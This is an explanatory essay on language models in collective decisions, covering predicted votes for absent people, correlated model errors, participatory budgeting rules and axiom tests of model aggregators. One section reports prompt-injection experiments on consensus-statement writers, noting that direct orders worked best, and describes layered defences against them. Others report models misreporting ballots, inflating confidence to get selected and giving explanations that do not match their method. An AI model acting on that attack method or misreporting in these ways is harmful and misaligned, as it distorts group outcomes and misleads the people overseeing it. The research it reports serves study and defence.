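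Leaving out race, by contrast, moved Claude's predicted Democratic share for Black voters from within 1 point of the truth to 18.5 points too low. Telling Claude to avoid under-representing the voter's racial or ethnic community also backfired, raising its error for Native American voters in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points, though that group had only 89 people. It would have been hard to guess in advance which of these changes would help, and Qi and colleagues could tell only by comparing the predictions with the respondents' own votes.

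These elections took place before the models were trained, so the models may have learned from published analyses of who voted for whom. No such analyses would exist for a new local question.

### Nine models, two effective votes

Asking several different models might seem a better remedy than asking the same one repeatedly, but it helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose k models are about equally reliable and φ is the mean correlation between the errors of any two. Averaging their answers then reduces random variation only as much as averaging

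k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent models would. This number is the panel's effective votes. Nine models count as nine when φ is 0 and as one when φ is 1. At φ = 0.44, they count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99. Adding more models can never raise the number above 1/φ, which is about 2.3 in this case.

The value of 0.44 comes from a test in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families chose the better of two AI-written answers. In the paper's main test, the same models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and labelled whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. In this test φ was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes.

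The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation of nine independent models with the same error patterns, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models on the real panel were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Choosing models from different companies did not make their errors independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors, with a similarity of 0.60.

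These labelling tasks have accepted answers, unlike elections, so φ may be different for predicted votes. The formula comes from survey sampling, though, and applies equally well to the errors that one model makes about different voters. If a model predicts the votes of 10,000 people and its errors have a mean correlation of only 0.01, the total is no more reliable than one from 99 independent predictions.

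### Delegates for absent voters in Aarau

*Generative AI Voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) is the largest test of whether voting rules can absorb these errors. The final version, published in *EPJ Data Science* in February 2026, covers 363 emulated elections. These elections combine different models, ballot formats, voting rules and profile details, but they use only a few real sets of voters, so they are not 363 separate tests.

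| Voters | Options | Ballot formats | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,010 from the US elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 | 2 candidates | Single choice | Majority |
| 3,314 from a survey in Aarau, Switzerland | 5 hypothetical projects | Single choice, approval, score | Majority, greedy, equal shares, Phragmén |
| 505 from Aarau's 2023 budget vote | 33 real projects | Single choice, approval, cumulative | Majority, greedy, equal shares, Phragmén |

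Each Aarau resident divided ten points among at least three projects on a cumulative ballot. The city had 50,000 Swiss francs to spend. The greedy rule, which most cities use, goes through the projects from most to least popular and funds each one that still fits the budget. The method of equal shares gives every voter an equal part of the budget. A project's supporters pay for it together, and the rule repeatedly funds whichever affordable project gives its supporters the most value for money. Phragmén's rule also lets supporters buy projects, but gives voters their money gradually.

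Six language models acted as delegates: GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, GPT-3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3 8B. Only three of them did so for the US elections. The fullest Aarau profiles included demographics, political interests, preferred project types and views on what makes a good result. For comparison, Majumdar and colleagues also trained a conventional neural network on the same information.

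Consistency here measures how often a delegate's ballot matches the person's own preference between two options. For final results, it is measured on pairs of one winning and one losing project. In the 2024 version, which covered three of the language models, individual consistency averaged 82.3% in the US elections, 27.2% in the five-project survey and 5.2% in the real budget vote. Leaving the person's project preferences out of the profile reduced consistency more than any other omission.

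Collective results were much closer. Equal shares and Phragmén's rule averaged 68.8%, about 31 points above the greedy rule. The neural network did slightly better than the language models, whose ability to write and reason gave them no visible advantage.

People's choices also stayed almost the same when the ballot format changed, with 97.1% consistency, while the language models' consistency ranged from 68.7% to 76.2%. Llama 3 8B was the most consistent model, but only because it kept choosing from a narrow set of projects, so a loss of diversity can be mistaken for reliability.

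### How much of the full-turnout result came back

For the main test, Majumdar and colleagues used 252 people who had voted in Aarau and completed surveys before and after. They identified three overlapping groups who seemed likely to abstain: 126 with low engagement, 115 with low digital literacy and 106 with low trust. They removed some or all of a group's votes, replaced some of those with delegates' votes and compared the winners with those at full turnout. If C₀ is the consistency without the absent voters and C₁ is the consistency after adding delegates, the recovery is

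(C₁ − C₀) / (1 − C₀).

If abstention reduces consistency to 80% and delegates raise it to 90%, they have recovered half the loss.

Under equal shares, GPT-3.5 delegates for 94 of the 126 people with low engagement recovered up to 50% more of the original result than delegates for randomly chosen voters. The corresponding gains were 40% for low digital literacy and 25% for low trust. These percentages are relative to what the delegates for random voters recovered, not shares of the original result. Equal shares and Phragmén's rule recovered 7.5% more than the greedy rule on average. GPT-4o mini did about as well as GPT-3.5, and both beat GPT-3 and Llama 3 8B.

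Delegates for likely abstainers helped more by restoring projects that had lost their place (1.66 on average) than by removing projects that had won only because of the abstentions (1.0 on average). Delegates for more active voters did no better than delegates for randomly chosen voters.

The "abstainers" had all voted and filled in two surveys, one of which asked what kinds of projects they liked. Real abstainers would have provided less information and might hold different views. In the five-project survey, the result under equal shares stayed the same when the likely abstainers dropped out, so there was no change for delegates to reverse.

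### Why cheap projects survive

Majumdar and colleagues attribute the resilience of equal shares to cheap projects, which need very little support. In Aarau, 1,703 people voted, so each controlled about 29 francs. A 500-franc project called "Ways of remembering" needed the full shares of 18 people, while a 25,000-franc water playground needed at least 852. If 200 people support the cheap project, delegates can get many of their votes wrong without affecting whether it is funded.

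The greedy rule is more sensitive to wrong votes than equal shares because it may spend half the budget on one project. A few wrong votes can change that project's rank, and with it whether several other projects are funded. When a random half of the voters did not vote, the greedy rule's list of winners changed by 3.59 projects on average, counting additions and removals, compared with 1.87 under equal shares.

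Part of this gap arises because equal shares selects more winners. According to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024), it funded 17 projects in Aarau, ten more than the greedy rule would have. With more winners, each change affects a smaller part of the result. Majumdar and colleagues still found an advantage after limiting equal shares to the same number of winners, but it was much smaller for random abstentions.

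Other experiments disagree about whether equal shares or the greedy rule is more stable. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, had 1,800 participants vote in four budgeting elections. Equal shares gave stable results across ballot formats and even when most people did not take part, while the greedy rule was sensitive to both. But Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes*, found the greedy rule more stable when they randomly altered approvals in 460 real budget votes. As the chance of redrawing each approval at random rose to 25%, the result became more likely than not to change in 77 votes under the greedy rule, 151 under Phragmén's rule and 187 under equal shares.

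These findings are compatible because they are based on different measures. Boehmer and colleagues counted any change, so swapping one 500-franc project for another counted as much as replacing every winner. Equal shares seems more likely to produce small errors and less likely to produce large ones, which is usually a good trade for a city budget.

It helps much less against bias. In Aarau, delegates tended to be less accurate for people who favoured projects for the elderly. If a model overlooks most of a small group's votes for the same reason, even a cheap project can fall short of the support it needs.

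### Close contests with one winner

An election for a single office lacks this resilience. It has no cheap projects that can still be chosen correctly despite the errors, and its result can't be partly right because only one candidate wins. If delegates' errors reduce the true winner's support from 51% to 49%, no voting rule that uses only the delegates' ballots can recover that winner.

Rules for ranked ballots differ in how well they withstand random errors. In *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022) swapped neighbouring candidates at random on artificial ballots. Copeland's rule, which scores candidates by their head-to-head wins minus losses, usually kept its winner longest. Borda came next, followed by Bucklin (which looks for the candidate who reaches majority support highest up the ballots),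 instant-runoff voting and plurality. Plurality probably does worst because it uses only the first place on each ballot, so a single swap at the top moves a whole vote from one candidate to another.

Elections with the same margin of victory can differ in this fragility. Suppose a beats b by 50 first places to 49 under plurality. If a's supporters all rank b second, a delegate that confuses one person's top two choices can make b the winner. If they all rank b last, a delegate would have to mistake someone's least favourite candidate for their favourite for b to win, which is much less likely. In artificial Borda elections with 100 voters and ten candidates, *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) found that leads of more than 50 points were very safe, while leads below 10 could be safe or fragile.

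All these experiments add unbiased noise, so they show how well a voting rule tolerates random mistakes by delegates. They don't test systematic errors, such as a model undercounting men's support for one party by ten points. Switching from plurality to Borda or Copeland would leave that bias in the ballots.

### Checking a result

Repeating the whole prediction several times is an easy first check. Running the voting rule on each set of predictions separately is better than merging the runs first, because it shows how often the winner changes. A stable winner rules out only random variation between runs, so this check would not have revealed Claude's errors about men.

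The next check is to shuffle the options and their ID numbers, since *LLM Voting* found order effects from both, and to vary the wording and layout of the prompt. In the Aarau study, changing the order rarely affected which projects a delegate chose, but Llama 3 8B picked two more projects on average when the list was in its original order.

A second model is most useful when it disagrees with the first, because then at least one of them must be wrong about the voter. Agreement suggests that both are right but doesn't prove it. In Kohli's main test, all nine models agreed on 319 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them.

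The margin then shows how much error would change the result. Suppose a motion passes by 5,200 votes to 4,800, and 3,000 of the 10,000 votes are predictions. If 200 predicted supporters would have voted against it, the result is a tie. That is 6.7% of the predictions, and Claude's error for men was larger than 6.7 points in all three elections. For ranked ballots or budgets, where the margin is harder to interpret, a platform can change predicted ballots at random, apply the rule again and count how often the winners change. The platform should also test errors that all favour one side.

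A platform that makes many decisions can concentrate its effort on the close ones. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, studied panels of seven models judging computer code and proved that replacing one model's vote can change a majority decision only when the split is 4 to 3. Using an extra test only on those splits therefore gave the same decisions as using it everywhere, with 16.2% of the calls. The panels were also less accurate on 4–3 splits, where they were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% overall.

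Only a human sample can reveal a bias that the models share. The platform can pick some of the absent people at random, ask them to vote and compare their answers with the predictions, overall and by group. The sample has to be fairly large. If 15% of predictions are wrong, the estimate of the bias from 100 people has a margin of error of about 7.6 percentage points, too wide to rule out the 6.7-point bias that would overturn the motion above. With 400 people, the margin is about 3.8 points.

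Some of the people selected won't reply, and they may be the ones whose preferences the model predicts least accurately. If the sample still can't rule out an error large enough to reverse the result, the platform should treat the vote as undecided and ask more of the absent people to cast their own votes.

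## Participants and models that try to steer the outcome

The previous section covered accidental errors. Participants can also cause errors deliberately, and they have more ways to do so in prose than on a ballot. A model that votes on someone's behalf may also misreport that person's preferences if a false ballot would bring a better result.

### What a text can do that a ballot cannot

A voter who ranks five candidates has 120 possible ballots and can try to steer the outcome only by submitting one that misstates their preferences. The voting rule gives that ballot the same weight as any other. By contrast, a participant who writes a 200-word opinion can include almost anything, and a model that reads many opinions together doesn't give them fixed weights.

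The simplest tactic is to exaggerate, which doesn't require stating any false facts. In the six-participant example, Process 1 chose statement A for P1, P2 and P3, then the compromise C for the other three. P5's true ratings are 4 for C and 6 for B. Suppose P5 exaggerates their anger at compromises so much that the discriminative query returns 0 for C. The lowest ratings in the second round are then 0 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C, so the process picks B. P5 gains two points and P6 loses one.

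Somebody can also add false accounts that repeat one opinion in different words. Independence of clones doesn't prevent this, because it protects an election against near-copies of a candidate, not of a participant. With 100 people and five statements, a group needs 20 members to deserve a statement. If somebody adds 25 false accounts, the threshold rises to 25, so the false accounts deserve a statement and an honest group of 20 no longer does. This works like ballot stuffing, except that the false accounts need convincing personal opinions, and a language model can now write 25 of them in seconds.

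A participant can also submit instructions for the model instead of an opinion. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and paper ballots have no equivalent.

### Prompt injection in consensus statements

The third chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, based on work with Zambrano, Grandi and Hidalgo, tests prompt injection on models that write consensus statements. The researchers kept 301 policy questions from the Habermas Machine's 2023 experiments in the UK and used 62 of them for the test. Each question asks whether something should happen and has three to six written opinions. The researchers replaced one opinion in a group with an injected text, then had seven fairly small models write statements from the original and altered groups.

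A classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels labelled opinions and statements as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous. The benchmark was the group's majority view, with separate rules for even splits and undecided majorities. The researchers kept only cases where the model had matched this benchmark before the attack, which left 35,521 pairs of statements. The misalignment rate is the share of these pairs in which the label changed, even if not in the direction the attacker wanted.

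Injected texts in favour of a proposal turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements and 58% of disagreeing ones into agreement. Injected texts against a proposal turned 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of agreeing ones into disagreement. Every model was more vulnerable to injection when its original statement was ambiguous, so answers to the most contested questions are the easiest to manipulate.

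Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, false authorities or invented statistics. So the main weakness seems to be that models fail to separate participants' texts from the operator's instructions. The researchers also matched the questions to parties' 2024 manifestos and found that, with nearly all the models, attacks succeeded more often when they favoured right-wing unionist parties than when they favoured left-wing pro-independence parties.

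Some of these changes may have had little to do with the instructions. Overwriting an opinion also removes a real participant's opinion, which can turn a 3–2 majority into a tie. An ordinary opinion on the attacker's side might also have changed some statements, and the test doesn't compare its effect with that of the instructions.

### What the defences achieved

The researchers built a defence for Llama 3.1 8B in three layers:

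1. A separate reasoning model, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, looks for injected texts and replaces them with a note that an opinion has been deleted.
2. Other models convert each remaining opinion into a stance and a short list of reasons, so the writer never sees the participant's own words.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the writer to list every stance, work out the majority and only then write the statement.

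| Defence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and a calculator for the count | 29.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and training to count | 20.2% |

The detector caught 99.3% of the injected texts and flagged no genuine opinions, yet the misalignment rate fell by only about ten points. With nearly all the attacks gone, most of the remaining errors must have another cause. The model probably couldn't reliably follow the majority view among the remaining opinions, which would also explain why training it to count helped most. The 57.9% misalignment rate without a defense therefore probably overstates the effect of the attacks.

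In the chapter's title, the reasoning behind the improvement refers to the trained counting procedure. Choosing a reasoning model was not enough by itself, since GPT-OSS 20B, one of the seven models in the vulnerability test, was also more vulnerable when its original statement was ambiguous. The test included none of the strongest models, so it can't show how well they would resist.

The full defence changed the labels of about 15% of statements even when there was no attack. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any published detector and write texts that it misses. The experiments covered only attacks in ordinary language, not strings of code-like text designed for machines.

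A model trained to follow the majority is easier to check, but its consensus statements may leave out the concessions that would make them acceptable to the minority. If all that matters is which side has more supporters, counting the stances with an ordinary program is safer than asking a model to write about them.

The test also leaves out the Habermas Machine's human votes, which a hijacked draft would still have to win. Gudiño-Rosero suggests similarly letting people choose among summaries before the model writes a consensus. Another suggestion is to write statements for small groups first and merge them later, so that an attack would initially affect only one group.

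Keeping participants' texts in separate prompts should help too. In *Generative Social Choice*, the prompt that predicts Ana's rating contains only Ana's answers, so instructions hidden in Ben's answers can't reach it directly. They can reach the prompt that writes new statements, but a statement still needs enough predicted supporters to get onto the slate.

### Can a model find a profitable false ballot?

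The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that under most voting rules, a voter can sometimes get a better outcome by casting a false ballot, but the voter still has to find a false ballot that works. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou et al., 2026) presents a benchmark that measures how often language models find one. Each election has five voters and three to five candidates. The model receives its assigned preferences, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, and returns a ballot.

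A program called the oracle then tries every ballot the model could have submitted. With five candidates, there are 120 possible rankings, or 32 possible sets of candidates under approval voting. For each ballot, the program computes the winner and finds that candidate's place in the model's true ranking. This identifies the best result the model could have achieved and every misreport that would have helped it.

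In one example under plurality voting, one voter puts a first, another puts b first, and the model's true ranking is c, b, a. An honest ballot from the model produces a three-way tie, which a wins on the tie-break. If the model puts b first instead, b wins by two votes to one. No ballot can make c win, so b is the best result the model can get.

The benchmark has 600 elections, spread evenly over plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant-runoff voting and Copeland's rule. A profitable misreport exists in exactly half of them. The plan is to test four model configurations with four prompts each, for 9,600 responses. The paper does not name the models and reports no results for them. Its only measured rates come from simple baselines:

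| Baseline | Found a profitable misreport | Found the best one | Misreported when it couldn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random valid ballot | 22.0% | 20.8% | 92.8% |
| Oracle | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The success rate expected by chance ranges from 12.8% under Borda to 29.9% under instant-runoff. A model with a 25% success rate would do about twice as well as chance under Borda but worse than chance under instant-runoff.

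The four prompts are meant to separate a model's willingness to misreport from its ability to get a better winner by doing so. One asks for an honest ballot, one asks for the best possible winner, one mentions the civic importance of honesty, and one casts the model as an expert in social choice. If a model misreports less after the civic reminder, the reminder has made it less willing. If it tries to get a better winner and fails, it lacks the ability.

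However, the last column of the table is a poor measure of willingness to manipulate, because it counts any ballot that differs from the true ranking, even when the difference cannot affect the result. Under plurality, for example, it counts a model as a manipulator if the model keeps its true favourite first but swaps two lower candidates.

The benchmark may also underestimate what a delegate could do in practice. It allows only 256 tokens per response and no tools, but a delegate that can run code could repeat the oracle's search almost instantly. Knowing the other ballots would be harder in a real election. Still, on a platform like Habermolt, where delegates can read everyone's opinions, a model could predict the other rankings and search for a ballot that does well against most of the likely ones.

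### Willingness and ability in related tasks

Measurements from tasks other than voting suggest that a model's willingness to steer an outcome can differ from its ability to do so. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash act for applicants to jobs, high schools and nurseries. Five applicants ranked five places, and a mechanism assigned each applicant one place. Every agent knew everyone's preferences.

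Under deferred acceptance, where an honest ranking is always an applicant's best choice, the models submitted honest rankings 95% of the time, while people in a comparable experiment did so about 55% of the time. Under a modified version that can reward misreporting, the models submitted honest rankings 87% of the time and people about 70%.

The models misreported far more under the Boston mechanism, which fills places permanently in each round and so puts applicants who list an unattainable place first at a disadvantage. Their false rankings often got them a better place there, but often backfired under the modified version of deferred acceptance. Gemini's rate of honest rankings was also mostly between 70% and 90% under top trading cycles, a complicated mechanism in which misreporting never helps. Under these last two mechanisms, the models were willing to misreport but poor at judging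 when it would help them.

Hoshino and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off, so it may do better with reasoning on. Some agents mentioned the name of the mechanism or its best strategy, although the prompt gave neither. Part of their honesty may therefore come from memorized textbook advice, which would not exist for a newly invented procedure.

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose among truthful and distorted reports under different audit rules. When the prompt showed the expected payoff of each report, they almost always chose the one with the highest payoff, whether or not it was truthful. When the prompt only described the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often, even under the rule that rewarded it.

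A model can exaggerate without working out how anyone else will vote. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models reported how confident they were in an answer. When selection depended on high confidence, the confidence they reported rose by 0.218 on average, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff. A payment rule that penalised inaccurate confidence reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. A delegate that writes opinions could overstate its user's feelings just as easily.

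### Strategyproofness when the input is prose

A voting rule is strategyproof if no participant can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. This definition assumes that each participant has only one honest ballot. When participants write prose instead, many different texts can honestly describe the same view, and a model may respond differently to each.

The definition can still be adapted. Let f be the whole procedure, including the prompt, the model and the voting rule. It takes everyone's texts and returns an outcome. Let tᵢ be participant i's text and t₋ᵢ the other participants' texts. The text tᵢ is a safe choice if

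uᵢ(f(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(f(t′, t₋ᵢ))

for every alternative text t′ and everything the others might write. A strong version of strategyproofness requires every honest text to be safe. A weak version requires only that each participant has some safe text, honest or not.

Even the weak version is usually impossible. In 1973, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a broader version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem that covers any finite set of messages, not just rankings. If the same conditions hold and participants may have any preferences over the outcomes, some participant's best message depends on what the others send. The theorem applies to a procedure that selects one consensus statement from prose, because a length limit makes the number of possible texts finite and a model with fixed settings and no randomness is a function of its input.

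Randomness allows only narrow exceptions. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof procedure involving chance must be a lottery over procedures that each either have only two possible outcomes or can be influenced by only one participant. Drawing one participant at random and adopting their text is strategyproof, but few groups would want that. A majority vote between two finished statements is also strategyproof on its own, though participants can still manipulate the steps that produced the statements.

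Another way to remove the incentive to lie is to restrict the preferences. Suppose five people want speed limits of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and each prefers limits closer to their own. If the group adopts the median, 40, the person who wants 60 gains nothing by asking for 100. (The same lie would raise an average from 40 to 48.) If people describe their views in prose, a model has to convert each text into a number, and the median rule protects against lying only in the numbers, not in the texts. If the model converts someone's honest text to 30 instead of 60, that person may have to exaggerate to be counted correctly, and the platform could not distinguish this correction from a lie.

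Payments could make honesty more attractive. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, studies advisers who submit written reports and receive payment according to a later evaluation. Honest advice remains the best choice if

γ > D + 2Lε,

where γ is how much an honest report earns over a dishonest one when advisers can't influence their own evaluation. D is the adviser's personal stake in the decision, L is how strongly the payment depends on the evaluation, and ε is how far the report can shift that evaluation. With γ = 0.5, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, honesty survives a personal stake of up to 0.3.

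This fits voting poorly, because people usually take part when they have a stake in the decision. The payments must also be based on something that can be evaluated. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) proposes scoring reviews by how well a language model can predict one from another, and warns that this can reward a shared style or empty summaries. Applied to political opinions, such a score could also penalise people for unusual views. Della Penna adds that his method does not solve the problems of false accounts and collusion.

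### Honest input in the proportionality theorems

The proof of BJR in *Generative Social Choice* relies on correct utilities, so it assumes that people have given enough honest information for the language model to work out what they want. It doesn't establish that honesty is in their interest, and P5's exaggeration shows that it may not be. Gibbard's theorem doesn't answer this question for slates, because it assumes that participants can have any preferences over outcomes, while the formal model of slates assumes that each person cares only about the statement assigned to them.

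Part of the guarantee holds even when some participants lie. Process 1 satisfies BJR for the utilities it receives, whether or not they are true. If every member of a large enough group is honest and the model reads them correctly, the process receives their true utilities, so the group has no valid objection. Other people's lies therefore cannot take away the group's representation, but they can still hurt an individual like P6. False accounts can also raise the number of people a group needs for the guarantee to apply.

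The same argument applies to the 2025 extension of *Generative Social Choice*, whose parameter β covers the model's worst prediction error for any participant. If a liar's apparent utilities count as real, β has to cover only the model's own mistakes, and the weaker guarantee still holds for groups whose members are all honest. If β were measured against the liar's true utilities instead, a single participant who misled the model by five points on a scale from 1 to 6 would make β 5, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

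## Testing a model that makes the collective choice itself

A group that reports its preferences honestly can keep its guarantee of representation because a fixed procedure turns utilities into a slate. If a language model instead chooses the outcome from everyone's preferences, the model is the voting rule. Nobody can prove that it satisfies an axiom, but a test can show that it violates one. Each axiom specifies how the outcome should respond to some change in the preference profile, so a tester can make that change and compare the model's answers before and after.

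### Five changes to the input

Each test starts with a profile and the winner that the model named, then makes one change.

| Axiom | Change | Outcome the axiom requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | List the same ballots in a different order | The same winner |
| Neutrality | Swap the options' names everywhere | The same winner under its new name |
| Monotonicity | Move the winner up on one ballot | The same winner |
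| Independence of clones | Add a paraphrase of one option next to it on every ballot | The same winner, or its paraphrase |
| Contraction consistency | Delete a losing option from the list and the ballots | The same winner |

To test neutrality, a tester should change the options' names and their positions separately, since *LLM Voting* found order effects from both. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose the best of several images for each of 300 prompts. It picked the first image in 51.8% of calls even when the researchers replaced the labels A to D with codes unrelated to the order, so the letter A was not the cause. A model unaffected by position would have picked the first image in 27.8% of calls. A model that picks a group's winner from a list could have the same bias, though this study did not involve a group.

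The clone test depends on a paraphrase that keeps the original meaning. If "the council will plant trees" becomes "the council may plant trees", some participants would no longer rank the two side by side, so the new text would not be a clone.

Contraction consistency and Arrow's independence axiom are easy to confuse because both are called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Contraction consistency is about removing options while everyone's preferences stay the same, whereas Arrow's axiom is about changing how participants rank options other than the two being compared, with none removed. The five-participant Borda election from the first section violates both, since a overtakes b either when c leaves the list or when b's two supporters move c to the bottom.

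Ordinary voting rules fail some of these tests too, so a failure doesn't always make a model worse than they are. Instant-runoff voting fails monotonicity, and the Schulze method fails contraction consistency in the 25-participant election with the majority cycle. Schulze elects c, but if a drops out, b beats c by 15 to 10. Any rule that follows the majority between two options fails in this election, because each of the three candidates loses to one of the others. Running a few standard rules on the same profiles shows how many failures are due to the profiles.

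Violations of anonymity and neutrality are harder to excuse because all the standard rules satisfy both axioms, but ties are an exception. If one of two participants prefers a to b and the other prefers b to a, a model that must name one winner has to violate one of the axioms. If it names a, anonymity requires a to win again after the two participants swap ballots. But swapping the names a and b on the original ballots produces the same new profile, and neutrality then requires b to win. The tester should therefore either allow the model to report a tie or exclude tied profiles.

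### When the answer changes by itself

Language models often answer the same prompt differently, so a different winner after reordering the participants doesn't by itself show a violation of anonymity. In a hypothetical example, a tester reorders the participants in 100 profiles, and the winner changes in 15. When the tester resends the original 100 prompts unchanged, the winner changes in 12. The difference of three is well within what chance would produce with 100 profiles.

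In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) measured this baseline for three models. Each model received two people's ratings of five options and chose one option for the pair. Du ran 250 of these rating profiles twice with the same abstract prompt, then presented the same ratings as a restaurant choice or a travel decision. The table shows how often the chosen option changed.

| Model | Identical prompt | Restaurant | Travel |
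|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 10.0% | 17.6% | 14.4% |

Claude's answers changed about as often when nothing in the input had changed as when the presentation had, while changing the presentation nearly doubled GPT's rate. Without the baselines in the first column, Claude would look the most sensitive to presentation. These baselines are probably higher than they would be for easy decisions, because all the profiles were hard cases in which two common rules disagree. A tester therefore needs to measure the baseline on the same profiles as the test.

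Even this comparison can miss a bias. Suppose a model picks a and b equally often for some profile, so two runs of the same prompt give different winners half the time. If reordering the participants raises a's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, the winners under the two orders still differ half the time, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. To find such a bias, the tester has to run each version many times and compare how often each option wins.

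### A model without a rule of its own

A model that isn't told how to combine preferences has to choose a method itself. In one of Du's cases, two people rated option C at 1 and 9 and option D at 4 and 4. C has the highest total, and D has the highest minimum. When the users let the models choose any reasonable method, GPT and Qwen recommended C, and Claude recommended D.

Du collected 600 invented profiles with this kind of conflict and another 600 built from real film ratings. When given no instruction about the method, GPT chose the option with the highest total in 95.5% of its answers on the invented profiles and 55.6% of those on the film ratings. Claude's figures were 43.9% and 26.9%, and Qwen's were 59.2% and 60.9%. These results make it hard to describe any of the models as following one rule, even approximately.

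The models could apply either rule when told to, finding the correct winner in all 1,500 trials that named one. But those profiles contained only ten ratings each. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, tested four small models on groups of up to eight people and 50 items. Accuracy began to fall above about 100 ratings and also depended on whether the prompt listed ratings by person or by item. An ordinary program would make no mistakes at any of these sizes.

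A model's explanation does not reliably describe the method it used. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025), four small models mostly recommended the items with the highest total ratings, but their explanations described averaging the ratings. This mismatch is harmless if everyone has rated every item, because the total and the average then give the same winner. But some explanations also mentioned user similarity or list diversity, which neither method takes into account.

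Du also found that the three models almost never named a winner in the conflict cases when users said that the model should not decide how to trade off their preferences. Instead, the models explained which option each method would favour and asked the users which method they wanted.

### What models do when told to be fair

The instruction "be fair" doesn't specify how a model should decide for a group. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, studied how three models from 2024 interpret it when they divide indivisible goods. A typical case had five people and 15 goods, with numbers showing how much each person valued each good. The prompt told the model to divide the goods fairly and return only the allocation, with no reasoning.

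The fairness measure was envy-freeness up to one good. An allocation satisfies it if nobody would prefer another person's share to their own once some single good is removed from the other person's share. When an allocation fails, a score of 35% means that somebody values their own share at only 35% of another person's reduced share. The welfare score is the sum of everyone's utilities as a percentage of the highest possible sum. For comparison, Cookson and colleagues ran an algorithm that maximises Nash welfare, the product of the utilities.

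| Method | Average fairness score | Average welfare score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 100% | 86% |

The models gave up a lot of fairness for a little more total welfare. The effect grew when the numbers people assigned to the goods differed more in size from person to person. If one person gives every good a higher number than another person does, giving that person everything produces the highest total. The models were fairer on real cases from the website Spliddit, where each user divides 1,000 points among the goods. Equal totals can't fully explain this, because the models were also fairer on the Spliddit cases than on artificial cases with similar totals.

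Changing the story from objects to a dead parent's heirlooms or a company's machines made little difference. Defining envy-freeness up to one good in the prompt raised the fairness scores, but they still fell as people's totals diverged. When the prompt presented the same requirement as a pure mathematics problem, with no mention of fairness or goods, GPT and Gemini no longer showed this decline, but Claude still seemed to favour total welfare. A group that wants a particular criterion therefore seems safer stating it mathematically than adding it to a request for fairness.

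It is less clear that the high welfare reflects a preference in the models, because assigning each good to whoever values it most is also the easiest calculation, especially for a model that cannot write out its reasoning. In an earlier draft, *Don't Try This at Home*, Cookson and colleagues drew all the values independently, which reduces the conflict between fairness and welfare. In that version, the Nash algorithm beat the models on both, so at least some of the unfairness came from poor problem-solving. Current models might be much better at solving these problems.

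The preference for totals is not universal either. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people and GPT-4 to pick the best compromise among three health proposals affecting three equal groups. In one example, the proposals saved the groups these amounts per medical visit:

| Proposal | Groups' savings | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 |
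| Two | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest sum and the third has the highest product. In cases like this, people who saw only the numbers chose the proposal with the highest product 54% of the time and the one with the highest sum 17% of the time. Charts strengthened the preference for the product. GPT-4 favoured the product even more than people did.

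The control cases undermine this apparent agreement. In these cases the sum and the product had the same winner, and GPT-4 mostly picked it no more often than chance in the simpler set of scenarios, where savings took only three possible values. So GPT-4 was probably not relying on the product when it chose the product's winner in the other cases. People without charts also struggled with these cases, choosing the shared winner 42% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 did beat chance on a second set with more varied numbers.

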